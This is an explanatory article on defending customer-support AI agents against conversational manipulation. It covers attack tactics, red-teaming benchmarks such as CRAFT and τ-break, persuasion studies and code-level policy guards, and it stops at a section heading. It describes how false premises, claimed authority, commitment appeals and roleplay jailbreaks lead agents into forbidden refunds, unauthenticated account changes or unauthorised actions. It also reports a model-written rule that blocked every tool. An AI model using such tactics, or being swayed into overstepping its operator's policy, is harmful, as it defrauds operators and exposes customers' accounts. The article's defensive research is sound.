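# Defending AI agents against conversational manipulation: hard policy boundaries, escalation detection and session isolation

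## How an agent can be argued into breaking its rules

An AI agent is a language model (a program that reads text and writes a continuation of it) that can also call tools to change things outside the conversation. A tool call is a structured request from the model to run a function, such as one that issues a refund or cancels a flight. Companies use such agents in customer support and give them a policy, which is a set of written rules on what the agent may do, for whom and under what conditions. Some customers try to talk the agent into breaking its policy, using tactics such as false premises, claimed authority, pressure or gradual requests. This is called conversational manipulation, and defending against it means preventing the forbidden action even when the agent has been persuaded to take it.

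In a hypothetical example, an online shop runs a support agent with tools to look up orders, issue refunds, change the email address on an account and create discount codes. The shop's policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, up to $200 without a person's approval. It requires fresh authentication, meaning new proof of identity, before an email change, because whoever controls the address can usually reset the password and take over the account. The policy has no rule yet about discount codes.

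### One stream of text

The software around the model runs in a loop. It sends the model one long text containing the system prompt (the operator's instructions, which the customer does not see), the tool descriptions, every message so far and every tool result, with markers showing who or what each part came from. The model then writes either a reply to the customer or a tool call. After a tool call, the software runs the function, adds the result to the text and sends the full text to the model again.

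*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested agents built this way. The system prompt was the policy, and at each turn the model decided on its own whether to write to the customer or call a tool. Nothing in the basic loop compares a tool call with the policy before the function runs. The model has the 30-day rule in its context and has been trained to give weight to the operator's text, so it mostly follows the rule. But it processes the customer's messages together with the rule, and those messages can change what it takes the rule to require in this case.

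τ-bench does enforce some rules in code. The retail function for exchanging items checks the order's status in the database and returns an error if the order has not been delivered, whatever the customer says in the chat. Other rules exist only as written instructions. For example, the airline's baggage allowance depends on membership tier and cabin class, but the model fills in how many bags the customer has to pay for. If a customer has convinced the model that she holds a tier she does not, it will fill in the wrong number.

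Yao and colleagues also removed the policy from the prompt to measure its effect. GPT-4o, the strongest model in their test, went from solving 61.2% of retail tasks to 56.8%, and from 33.2% of airline tasks to 10.8%. The airline's rules are harder to guess, so the model needed the written policy more there. On retail tasks it had relied largely on common sense, which is risky when a customer tells a plausible story.

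Nik Kale, a member of the Coalition for Secure AI, writes in CIO's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026) that a system prompt is "a suggestion, not an enforcement mechanism". That probably understates its effect, since models follow their prompts most of the time. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), OpenAI also expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a human employee does. Still, an operator has to measure how often a model follows a rule in its prompt, whereas a rule enforced in code needs no such estimate for the cases it covers.

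### The user, or a hidden instruction

When an agent reads an email or a web page, the model receives text from whoever wrote it, as well as from the customer. Instructions hidden in such material are called indirect prompt injection. The meaning of "prompt injection" varies by source. OpenAI keeps the term for instructions in external content, while Fast Company applies it to things that customers type into a company's chatbot.

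In indirect injection, a third party attacks and the user is usually the victim, so an operator can aim to have the agent treat text from documents as information and never as a command. This does not help against conversational manipulation, where the attacker is the customer, because the customer is entitled to make requests and the agent's job is to carry them out. The customer can also read each refusal and try something else.

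The techniques have been converging, though. OpenAI describes an attack email that outside researchers reported to it in 2025. The email referred to a supposed meeting the week before and claimed that the assistant had full authorization to handle employee data, and it worked half the time in testing. OpenAI adds that filters that classify incoming text as malicious or ordinary usually miss attacks this mature, because they would have to detect a lie, often without the context to do so. The same problem arises in the shop, where "My parcel never arrived" reads the same whether or not it is true.

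### Five ways to argue with a shop

The first form of manipulation is the false premise. A customer says her order came last week when it came 45 days ago. A model that accepts the date can apply the 30-day rule correctly and still issue a refund the policy forbids. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) gives an airline example in which a traveller falsely claims to have bought insurance. The paper introduces CRAFT, an automated attacker that plays such customers. Leaving out a disqualifying fact can have the same effect as a false claim.

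Claimed authority is a false premise about the speaker, or about someone the speaker says is backing the request. The customer writes that he manages one of the shop's branches and has already approved a $350 refund. He has reason to claim this because a real manager's approval would make the refund legitimate.

Insistence and emotional pressure add no fact that changes what the policy requires. For example, an agent correctly refuses a customer's request for money, and the customer asks a fourth and a fifth time, then writes that he cannot pay his rent without it. This may well be true, but the agent should still refuse under the policy, and each further round is another chance for the model to give in.

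With gradual requests, no single message need look wrong. A customer asks for $60 back because a lid is scratched, then $80 because the parcel was late, then $90 for a missing part. Every refund is under $200 and together they come to $230. (Whether the limit applies to each refund or to the sum, the policy as worded does not specify, and somebody will have to decide.)

The last kind of argument is a claim about an earlier conversation, such as "your colleague promised me this yesterday" or "I proved who I was this morning". The agent cannot check the claim unless the operator has given it a record of that conversation, and a polite support agent is inclined to honour a promise its employer seems to have made.

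Real customers combine these approaches. A customer can tell a sad story that rests on a false premise, and a claim that the company promised something yesterday is often a claim of authority as well.

### Three defences

OpenAI borrows a distinction from security engineering between sources and sinks. A source is a way to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. An attacker needs both. A support agent cannot remove the source, because customers have to be able to write to it, so its defenses have to restrict the sink. OpenAI compares the agent to a human support worker who can hand out refunds. The employer expects customers to mislead the worker now and then, and uses other systems to cap what a misled worker can give away.

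A hard boundary is a cap of this sort, a check in code outside the model that blocks a forbidden action whatever the model has been persuaded of. It protects against false premises and claimed authority because the refund function can read the delivery date and any manager's approval from the system of record, the database that the operator treats as the truth about orders, identities and approvals. It also protects against insistence, since the fifth identical call gets the same error as the first. But it can't check facts that no database holds, such as whether the kettle arrived cracked.

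Escalation detection examines the whole conversation for a user's gradual movement toward a restricted action, which a check on one action at a time can miss. It can also pick up insistence, where the pattern of asking is the warning sign.

Session isolation defends against claims about earlier conversations. A session is one continuous conversation with its own context, identity and permissions, and isolation stops permissions, approvals and unverified statements from carrying over to another session. A customer who proved her identity this morning must prove it again in a new session before the agent changes her email address. If a customer says a colleague promised a refund yesterday, the agent accepts the claim only after finding the promise in the system of record.

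### Stories that need checking

Much of the evidence that this happens in practice consists of screenshots, and some of the best-known ones are disputed. In March 2026 a LinkedIn post appeared to show Pepper, the restaurant chain Chipotle's chatbot, answering coding questions. CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) reported the episode as fact and said that Chipotle had since fixed the bot. Sally Evans, a Chipotle spokeswoman, then told CIO that the post had been Photoshopped and that Pepper does not use generative AI and cannot code. She did not answer follow-up questions, and CIO called the case unconfirmed.

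Gizmodo's later article *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* contradicts her. It reports that Pepper did write Python, that one developer connected it to a coding program, and that Chipotle changed the product to stop him. But the article quotes no comment from Chipotle and doesn't explain how Amelia, the conversation system it says Pepper runs on, could write code, so the case is best left open.

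The evidence is even weaker for the McDonald's version, in which a support bot supposedly debugged software for free. A source told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence of it and that the screenshots were believed to be fakes, but this denial is not quite a company statement because the source is anonymous.

Other cases are better documented. CIO got Amazon's bot to stray in the same way. McLaughlin and Holmes, in *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild*, report that Sierra, whose researchers built τ-bench, apologised to Gap after a user talked a Gap.com chatbot into discussing sex toys and Nazi Germany. Fortune (2024) describes an older case in which the parcel company DPD's chatbot called itself useless after a frustrated customer prodded it.

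In all of these cases, the chatbot only produced text. The same was true in 2023, when a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a $76,000 car for one dollar. The dealership did not honour the deal, according to CX Foundation, but an agent with a working sales tool might have completed it. The more serious precedent is the takeover of Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support chatbot. NHIMG, a site that tracks breaches of software identities, puts the number of accounts taken over at 20,225.

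### Measuring it

Controlled tests are better evidence than anecdotes of how often manipulation works. Their basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of manipulation attempts that end in the forbidden action. Nakash and colleagues point out that this differs from the agent's failure rate. If an agent botches a cancellation that the attacker wanted, both the agent and the attack have failed.

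Attackers can try again, so two further measures count repeated tries. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, and it suits attackers, who need only one. PASS^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced for agents, is the share of tasks done correctly in all k tries. If a test runs the same task n times and c runs succeed, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

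PASS^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Both are then averaged over the tasks. Suppose an attack works in one run of four. Its success rate is 25%, its pass@2 is 50% and its pass@4 is 100%. An agent that handles a task correctly in three runs of four has a PASS^1 of 75%, a PASS^2 of 50% and a PASS^4 of zero. Small rates grow quickly: an attack that works 5% of the time succeeds at least once in 20 independent tries with a probability of about 64%.

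τ-bench, the source of PASS^k, has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. A second language model plays the customer, and the score depends mainly on whether the database ends up in the one state that the policy and the customer's wishes allow. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single try, but its PASS^8 was under 25%. Those are 2024 scores and no guide to current models. The distance between the two numbers is the lasting lesson, since a shop meets the same request thousands of times.

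*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added 114 telecom tasks in which the simulated customer also has tools and can, for example, switch a phone's airplane mode on or off. Tying the customer to a simulated phone also made the customer more reliable, with an error rate of 16% compared with 40% in τ-bench's retail tasks.

Neither benchmark was designed to measure manipulation. Nakash and colleagues object that τ-bench assumes a customer with no strategy, and *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a newer test with emotional customers, lists both older benchmarks as lacking emotional behaviour. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent can break the policy and still earn full marks if the final database is correct, for example by issuing a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation.

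## How well instructions and training withstand persuasion

Before building checks around an agent, an operator can try to make the model harder to persuade. The system prompt can state that the policy outranks anything the customer writes, and the software can repeat the policy throughout a long conversation. The model's developer can also train it to put the operator's instructions first. None of these measures changes what the agent's tools can do, so how much an operator can safely leave to the model depends on how often a persistent customer still persuades it to break the policy.

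### Customers who know the policy

The most direct evidence comes from CRAFT, an automated attacker that Nakash and colleagues at IBM published in June 2025. It combines several language models. One identifies the rules that block a request, one plans a false premise that would satisfy those rules, and one lists true facts that the customer should not mention. A final model holds the conversation.

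To measure its success, the researchers turned τ-bench into a security test called τ-break. They ran an agent with no policy on the 50 airline tasks, compared its actions with the correct ones and reviewed the differences by hand. In 20 tasks, the customer wanted an action the policy forbids, and getting the agent to take it became the attacker's goal. For the retail tasks, where most requests were legitimate, they added a rule that the agent must verify a secret token before changing an order, and a tool for verifying it. The tool always reports a failure, so an agent that changed an order in any of the 30 retail tasks had broken the rule. They ran each task four times.

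With GPT-4o as both attacker and agent, CRAFT got the agent to take the forbidden action in 70.0% of airline runs. A simulated customer who asked for the same thing without any strategy succeeded in 42.5%. Emotional pressure worked in 50.0%, while insistence and a forged notice of a policy change each worked in 47.5%. A widely circulated jailbreak text that tells the model to play a character without rules worked in 35.0%, less often than simply asking. An operator who tests an agent only with well-known jailbreak texts would greatly overestimate its resistance to manipulation.

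Each of these figures comes from 80 runs over 20 tasks, so it could easily be ten points off. CRAFT's lead over the plain customer is probably not due to chance, but the differences between insistence, emotional pressure and plain asking could be.

Most of CRAFT's strength came from the false premise. When the researchers removed the model that plans it, the success rate fell to 46.6%. An agent that had rejected a false premise often accepted it when the customer raised it again later, but a firm refusal typically ended the attack.

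The retail rates were much lower. GPT-4o changed an order without authentication in 2.5% of runs, and CRAFT succeeded at least once in four tries on 6.7% of the tasks. For Qwen2.5 70B, an open model from Alibaba, the rates were 31.7% and 46.7%. "Authenticate first" leaves less room for argument than an airline's fare rules, which may be why GPT-4o followed it better. Still, a line of code in the order function requiring a successful token check would have reduced all these rates to zero.

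### Stricter prompts and reminders

Nakash and colleagues then tried three defences that change only the text the model receives. The first is a ranking prompt, which puts the policy between special tags and instructs the model to rank the policy above other system instructions, and those above the user. The second repeats the full policy before each reply. The third uses a separate model to select the rules relevant to the customer's request and repeats only those.

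The table gives CRAFT's success in the airline tasks with GPT-4o as the attacker. The averages cover five agents: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, LLaMA-3.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5.

| Defence | GPT-4o, one try | GPT-4o, at least once in four | Five agents, one try | Five agents, at least once in four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 85.0% | 68.5% | 88.0% |
| Ranking prompt | 57.5% | 80.0% | 64.0% | 84.0% |
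| Full policy repeated | 52.5% | 75.0% | 56.8% | 79.0% |
| Relevant rules repeated | 36.2% | 55.0% | 51.5% | 76.0% |

Repeating the relevant rules nearly halved the attack success rate against GPT-4o, but only reduced it from 80.0% to 71.2% against Qwen2.5 and did not help DeepSeek-V3. With GPT-4o as the attacker, the main results give an undefended rate of 53.8% for DeepSeek, which the table above uses, and the rates with each defence are one to four runs out of 80 higher. The paper's own comparison shows a larger increase because it uses an undefended rate of 48.8%, which matches the result of DeepSeek attacking itself. An operator therefore can't assume that a reminder that worked on one model will work on another.

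The ranking prompt had little effect on average. Nakash and colleagues suspect that a model may recognise the order of importance but not act on it consistently, and they suggest training as the remedy.

The best result in the table may also overstate how well the method works. The researchers selected the relevant rules once per task, before the conversation began, whereas a live agent knows only what the customer has told it so far, and a manipulative customer leaves things out. τ-break also contains no legitimate requests, so it cannot show whether the reminders made an agent turn away customers it should have served, which is the usual drawback of a stricter prompt.

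### Training a model to rank instructions

Researchers at OpenAI proposed training of this kind in April 2024 under the name "instruction hierarchy". A model that ignored every instruction in a lower-ranking message would be safe but nearly useless. Willison (2024) noted in his summary of the proposal that some of these instructions are harmless, and that the model should learn to tell whether they conflict with higher-ranking ones.

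The current ranking, according to OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), puts system messages first, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool outputs. The system level belongs to the company that provides the model. A shop that builds an agent on that model writes at the developer level, so its refund policy outranks a customer's instructions.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule with sets. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, counting from the highest. Then

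Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some response lies in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if none does.

Suppose a shop's policy rules out refunds after 30 days, so the model can choose only among responses that follow that policy. If a customer asks for an answer in Spanish, the model can narrow its choice to the permitted responses in Spanish. If she then demands a refund for an order that arrived 45 days ago, none of the remaining responses grants it, so the model should not act on the demand.

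But if she claims the order came last week, her request no longer appears to conflict with the policy, and the ranking gives the model no reason to doubt the date. A model could follow the hierarchy perfectly and still be fooled by the tactic that accounted for most of CRAFT's success.

IH-Challenge is a set of tasks for training models to follow higher-ranking instructions over lower-ranking ones. Each task has a simple high-ranking instruction, such as to answer only in valid JSON or never to reveal a PIN, and a blank space for a lower-ranking message. An attacker model fills the blank, tries its message on the current version of the model in training, receives a grade and revises the message within a fixed number of attempts. The model in training then answers the final message several times. A short Python program grades each answer, and reinforcement learning makes the passing answers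 more likely. The researchers preferred a program to a model as judge because the model in training can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing those counts as a failure, so the model can't earn full marks by refusing everything.

Guo and colleagues applied this to GPT-5 Mini, a smaller model from OpenAI's GPT-5 generation. When human testers adapted their attacks to its answers, the model kept to the higher-ranking instruction 63.8% of the time before training and 88.2% after. On a test of conflicts between developer and user, correct responses rose from 83% to 95%. The model did not become noticeably more likely to refuse harmless requests, and its score on one outside test of this went from 91% to 90%. It became slightly less pleasant to use, with its score on a measure of users' preferences falling from 0.46 to 0.40.

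This is a large improvement, and failures in the human test fell by about two thirds. But these are the developer's own figures for an internal version of one model. The training also covers only conflicts that a program can grade, because Guo and colleagues deliberately left out ambiguous ones. The newer *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) also builds its examples by running programs, using pairs of text-processing instructions. Neither method trains a model to question factual claims, such as a claim that a parcel arrived last week, which is a different kind of problem.

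### The effect of a small agreement

A user can try to persuade an agent without making a false claim about an order or a ticket. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested seven principles of persuasion from social psychology, including authority, liking and commitment. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning enabled, so that each model worked through the request before replying. They asked the models for help making one of six regulated substances, using either a prompt that applied one of the principles or a similar prompt that did not. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, for a total of 126,000.

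Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%, with increases for every principle on every model, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. Claimed authority raised compliance from 25% to 35%, and an appeal to a shared identity raised it from 23% to 45%. A small prior commitment had the largest effect, raising compliance with the real request from 47% to 83% when the model had first answered an easier, related question.

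The researchers chose substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied, because persuasion can have the most effect there. The percentages therefore don't show how often these models comply with dangerous requests in general. The conversations also didn't involve a shop's policy or a tool call, but they resemble customer support in one respect, since many refund requests are borderline too.

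An earlier version of the study, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), found that persuasion raised GPT-4o mini's compliance from about 33% to 72%. The smaller rise in 2026 suggests that reasoning helps models resist, and the researchers found comments in the models' reasoning that a user was flattering them. But they point out that the earlier study used an easier request, to insult the user, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to the models.

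The commitment result has more than one explanation. In Meincke and colleagues' example, the comparison conversation lacks the easier first question altogether. The model's own earlier answer might have made it more likely to comply with the harder request, even if nothing like commitment was involved.

In *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, Boots (2026) tested how reminding an agent of an earlier agreement affects its behaviour. In the experiment, one agent agrees to help another check a document, and the other later asks it to release the document, which its user has not authorised. Both versions of the conversation contain the same agreement and request, but in one the second agent adds that the first has already agreed to help and should follow through. That appeal raised the share of cases in which the agent tried to take the unauthorised step from 43.3% to 96.7%.

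Boots tested only one small model, Qwen3-4B, on two fictional tasks, and the persuader was another agent instead of a customer. Larger models may well do better. His scoring method is still useful because it separates what the agent requests from what the software carries out, and a permission check outside the model can stop an action the agent has requested.

In the shop, properly granting a customer's request for a $10 credit may make her next request more likely to succeed.

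### Newer models are not always firmer

If model-level defences improved steadily with each generation, an operator could wait. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, gives a reason for caution. The benchmark has 100 attack scripts across ten kinds of customer service, including airlines, hotels and banks, and all of them seek some unauthorised benefit. Two language models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored each reply from 0 to 5 for how far it complied, and a score of 4 or more counted as a successful attack. After an adjustment for the kind of service and for differences between the judges, the success rates were:

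| Model | Attack success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 26.5% | 20.9–31.7% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% | 16.1–26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 10.2–19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 5.7–12.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.5% | 3.9–10.7% |

GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o, which was released more than a year earlier, and their intervals do not overlap. One possible reason is that a model that is better at following instructions is also better at following an attacker's instructions, but Zhang's data don't show whether this is true.

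The benchmark is fairly rough. It scores only the first reply, so it cannot distinguish a model that wavers and then refuses from one that gives in. The models had no tools, so a "success" is only a promise in text, and no money moved. Both judges graded their own replies as well as those of the other models. Zhang describes the results as diagnostics within the benchmark, not real-world risk rankings.

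An attack success rate depends heavily on the test. GPT-4o's was 8.5% here and 70.0% against CRAFT. Zhang used fixed scripts and a single reply, while CRAFT had the policy and could argue for up to 30 turns. Airline support was a weak point in both studies. In Zhang's, attacks on it succeeded about 56% of the time, twice the rate for hotels, the next highest, and many times the rate for second-hand marketplaces. Airline rules have many exceptions that a customer can claim, which may explain the weakness, although neither study tested this.

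All the models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, so an operator has to measure the one it intends to use.

### The NIST proof

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev had made the argument in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), which extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to the checks that companies place on AI systems. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the journal version in May 2026 (Vassilev, 2026).

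The proof treats prompts as strings of text and guardrails as a checker that confirms a statement only when it can verify a proof of it. The first version allows prompts of any length and unlimited computing power. The number of forbidden prompts is then infinite, since anyone can lengthen one by adding a harmless sentence. The second version limits prompts to a finite context window, but the possible prompts still vastly outnumber the rules.

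Vassilev then considers the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n". For any n, this is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, because only finitely many programs have length n or less. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of these prompts. A program could then search through prompts and proofs until it found a verified case, and output that x. This program's length grows only with the logarithm of n, so for a large n the program is shorter than n, which makes the verified statement false. The checker therefore cannot verify any true statement of this form when n is large.

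The proof does not establish the announcement's claim that there will always be a prompt that makes a system disregard its rules. It uses a familiar argument from logic about the length of programs that output x. A filter only needs to recognise x as forbidden, and the proof does not show that the checker fails to do this. A filter that blocks every message, for example, is finite and lets no prompt through, though it would be useless to a shop. With a finite context window, a complete list of forbidden prompts exists in principle, but nobody could compile it.

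The argument also does not apply to a hard boundary such as the refund function's date check, because that check does not depend on judging whether a prompt is acceptable.

Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating the guardrails, and limiting the damage when one of them fails. This advice doesn't depend on the theorem, and the experiments above are a better reason to follow it.

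### Which actions to leave to the model

There is a good case for relying on the model where possible. No policy covers every situation. If a customer spends day 30 in hospital, a 30-day limit enforced in code will still apply to her on day 31, while a capable model can recognize that her case is unusual. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that training can make a model firmer without making it refuse honest requests more often. Employees also have to write each coded rule and keep it up to date.

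But a dishonest customer would also claim a hospital stay, and the model may not be able to tell from the conversation alone which customers are honest. More flexibility helps honest and dishonest customers alike. The operator can let the model recommend an exception and have a human employee grant it, which keeps the model's judgement without letting the model move money on the strength of a good story.

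How much a nonzero failure rate matters depends on the action. The expected loss is the number of attempts times the success rate times the loss from each success. Suppose the shop faces 1,000 manipulation attempts a year and 2.5% succeed, which is GPT-4o's single-try rate in the retail tasks. If the 25 successful attempts are for refunds, and code enforces the $200 limit, the shop loses at most $5,000. It may reasonably prefer that to annoying thousands of honest customers with extra checks. If the successful attempts are instead for changes of email address, 25 people lose control of their accounts, and restoring the address later does not undo what an intruder has read or ordered in the meantime. With a model that fails a third as often, about eight people would still lose control of their accounts.

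The true number could well be higher, because customers can try again and CRAFT, unlike a determined attacker, did not learn from its failed attempts. Vassilev also points out that attackers who find a weakness in one company's system soon exploit it in others that share it, so a story that works on one support agent may spread to every shop using the same model.

The shop can therefore let the model explain the policy, find the order, choose between a replacement and a refund when the policy allows both, and give small credits under a limit that code enforces. Email changes and other actions the shop cannot reverse need a hard boundary. A well-trained model with a clear prompt still helps with those actions, because it will refuse most forbidden requests before they reach the boundary and can tell the customer why.

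## Turning a written policy into checks on each action

Some customers will still persuade the agent, so OpenAI recommends limiting what a successful manipulation can achieve by building the controls a human employee would have in a similar situation. For example, ChatGPT has a mechanism called Safe Url that tries to detect when the assistant is about to pass information from a conversation to a third party. When it does, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer.

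OpenAI gives no success rates for these controls. The case for using them hardly depends on such figures when code can check an action completely, as with a refund over a fixed limit. But people write policies for other people to read, and much of what they write is hard to translate into code.

### From sentences to conditions

The operator first lists every tool the agent can call and marks the ones that change something, such as a tool that issues refunds but not one that looks up orders. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) marks six tools for the airline tasks in τ²-bench. One books flights, one cancels them, three change reservations in different ways, and one sends compensation certificates.

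Next, the operator breaks every policy rule for each marked tool into conditions that are true or false when the agent makes the call. The operator then identifies the information needed to check each condition. Some conditions can be checked from the call's arguments alone (the values the model fills in, such as the order number and the amount). Others need a lookup in the system of record, and the rest depend on what the customer and the agent said to each other.

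For the shop's refund tool, the result might look like this:

| Condition | What settles it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The amount is more than zero | The call's arguments | Code |
| The order belongs to the authenticated customer | System of record | Code |
| Delivery was at most 30 days ago | System of record | Code |
| All refunds on the order total $200 or less, or an employee has approved the total | Arguments and system of record | Code |
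| The money goes back to the original payment method | System of record | Code, with no account number among the arguments |
| The customer has agreed to this refund | The dialogue | A verifier, or a button the customer presses |
| The item arrived damaged or incomplete | The dialogue, perhaps with a photo | Judgement, within the limits above |

The original policy contained only the 30-day rule and the $200 limit, so whoever writes the table has to decide what the policy left open. Here the shop has applied the limit to the total refunded on each order. If a customer asks for $60, then $80, then $90, the code allows the first two refunds and blocks the third.

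Removing an argument from a function is often better than checking it. If the refund function always pays the original card, the model has no account number to fill in, so nobody can talk it into sending the refund elsewhere. Similarly, the function that charges for bags in τ-bench could work out from the database how many to charge for.

Kang and colleagues classified all 43 conditions in the τ²-bench airline policy by hand. They could check 14 from the tool call's arguments, with some arithmetic. The other 29 required the dialogue or an earlier lookup, so they conclude that a check that receives only the call cannot enforce about two thirds of the policy.

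Ten of those 29 conditions are labeled as needing only a lookup, such as whether a payment method is in the customer's profile or whether a flight has already departed. A program with database access can check these, so code could handle 24 of the 43 conditions in total. The other 19 involve the dialogue. Other companies' policies will divide differently, but separating what code can check from what involves the dialogue matters when deciding how much to leave to a model.

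Kang and colleagues also prove what a check loses when it lacks information. Let H be the history of the conversation, A the proposed call, and p(H, A) the probability that the call complies with the policy given both. A guard that receives only the call has to give the same score to A after every possible history. If its error is the squared difference between the score and the truth, the smallest average error it can achieve is

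E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | A)]

The first term remains even for a guard that receives the full history, and the second is the error added by leaving the history out. Suppose the agent makes the same call, an $80 refund on the same order, in every conversation, but the customer has agreed to it in only half of them. Then p is always 1 or 0, so the first term is zero and the second is 1/4. A guard that sees only the call can do no better than answer "50%" every time. More computing power can't help, because the guard lacks the input it needs. This applies to models as much as to code. For example, a language model that cannot look up the delivery date has the same problem with the 30-day rule.

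### Intercepting the call

In the basic agent loop, the software runs whatever function the model calls. Kang and colleagues add a check at that step. Calls that only read information run without a check, but the software sends any call that would change something to the checker first. If the checker blocks the call, the function never runs, and the model receives an error message explaining what is missing. The model can then ask the customer for the missing information or explain the refusal.

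In pseudocode, the check for the refund tool might be:

```
before issue_refund(order_number, amount):
    order = orders.find(order_number)
    total = refunds.sum_for(order_number) + amount

    block if order.customer is not the authenticated customer
    block if order.delivery_date is missing
    block if order.delivery_date is more than 30 days ago
    block if amount is zero or less
    block if total is more than order.price
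    block if total is more than $200
             and approvals has no entry for this order and total
    otherwise run issue_refund
```

No line here uses the conversation, so a false delivery date or a claimed approval makes no difference.

This check is a hard boundary only if every route to the refund function goes through it. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, call this requirement complete mediation. They acknowledge that their monitor cannot stop actions that bypass the software it watches, such as data sent over a raw network connection. The shop can avoid most of this problem by putting the check inside the refund function. The check should also block the refund if the order database doesn't respond, which engineers call failing closed.

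The running total can also be out of date when an agent makes several calls at once, which Palumbo and colleagues found in about a third of the airline turns in which an agent used tools. If the shop's software checked two $150 refunds before recording either, both would pass. The check and the refund therefore have to be a single database transaction, so that the second call waits until the first is recorded.

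### Having a model write the rules

A long policy needs many such checks, and several research groups use a language model to write them. ToolGuard (Zwerdling and colleagues, 2025) turns a policy document into Python guards for each tool. According to *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a model produces examples of calls that follow or break the policy, the software derives tests from them, and the model revises each guard until it passes. The guards can query the database but do not receive the conversation.

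Winston and colleagues (2026) instead translate the policy into logical formulas and use the Z3 solver to check whether a proposed call is consistent with them. This suits rules that combine several quantities, such as the airline's limit of one travel certificate, one credit card and three gift cards per booking. But the solver can use only the values in the formulas, and Kang and colleagues note that these do not include the dialogue.

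Palumbo and colleagues' system, first published as PCAS and now called FORGE, also records the conversation. It builds a graph in which every message, tool call and tool result is an event, with an arrow to each later event it may have influenced. The rules are in Datalog, a language that derives new facts from recorded ones. A rule for the shop could block a refund over $200 unless the events leading up to it include an approval for that order from the approval system. Before each action, a monitor gathers facts about the call, the authenticated user and the preceding events, then applies the rules. A rule that denies the action overrides any rule that allows it.

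Datalog can search text for words but cannot interpret it. Kang and colleagues point out that the PCAS airline rules look for keywords in messages, so a paraphrase can defeat them. The airline confirmation rule also accepts agreement anywhere in a customer's earlier messages without tying it to a reservation, so agreeing to one change satisfies the rule for every later change. The retail rules are stricter and accept an old confirmation only if the agent's proposal named the same order and matches the call.

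On τ²-bench, FORGE raised the average PASS^4 of three models from 58.0% to 67.3% on airline tasks and from 71.9% to 74.6% on retail tasks. The median decision took less than a millisecond. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 76% to 68% on the airline tasks, but probably not because of the monitor, since the net loss of four tasks came entirely from the 48 tasks in which the monitor blocked nothing. GPT-5.2 gained 14 tasks, including four with no blocked calls. Chance alone can apparently move a score on this 50-task benchmark by about four tasks, or eight points.

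Rules that a model writes also need checking before use. Yu and colleagues had a model extract rules from the τ²-bench policies and found that it had turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. The blocked tools included the two that perform authentication, so the agent could never use any tool. Another rule required the customer's confirmation before the agent could look up a flight's status. A much larger model made some of the same mistakes. Their compiler, NOMOS, finds such faults by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their arguments. It repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for the airline policy and 13% for the retail policy.

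Other faults appear only in use, so Yu and colleagues replay the rules over recorded conversations of an agent without guards. During development, one rule would have refused 95.9% of the relevant calls in conversations that had ended correctly, which made the fault easy to spot. A shop with a few months of logs can run the same test before it turns on a new rule.

With the checked rules in place, the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on retail tasks. The agent was a fairly small open model, gemma-4-26B, and the count covers only the clauses the researchers had encoded as a reference. The starting airline figure drops to 36.8% under a more permissive reading of the confirmation clause, which lets the agent confirm changes in a batch. Somebody has to decide what a rule means before code can enforce it, as with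 the shop's $200 limit.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest formal guarantee. They write the policy in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs, and prove that their checking procedure matches the rules' formal meaning. In tests with five Qwen models, unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbade, and guarded agents made none. The guarded result follows from the design, because the same Lean policy blocks calls and defines which ones are forbidden. No proof can show that the Lean policy matches the intended meaning of the English one. Palumbo and colleagues note the same limit in their translations into Datalog, and recommend checking that every written requirement has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the text.

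### A verifier that reads the conversation

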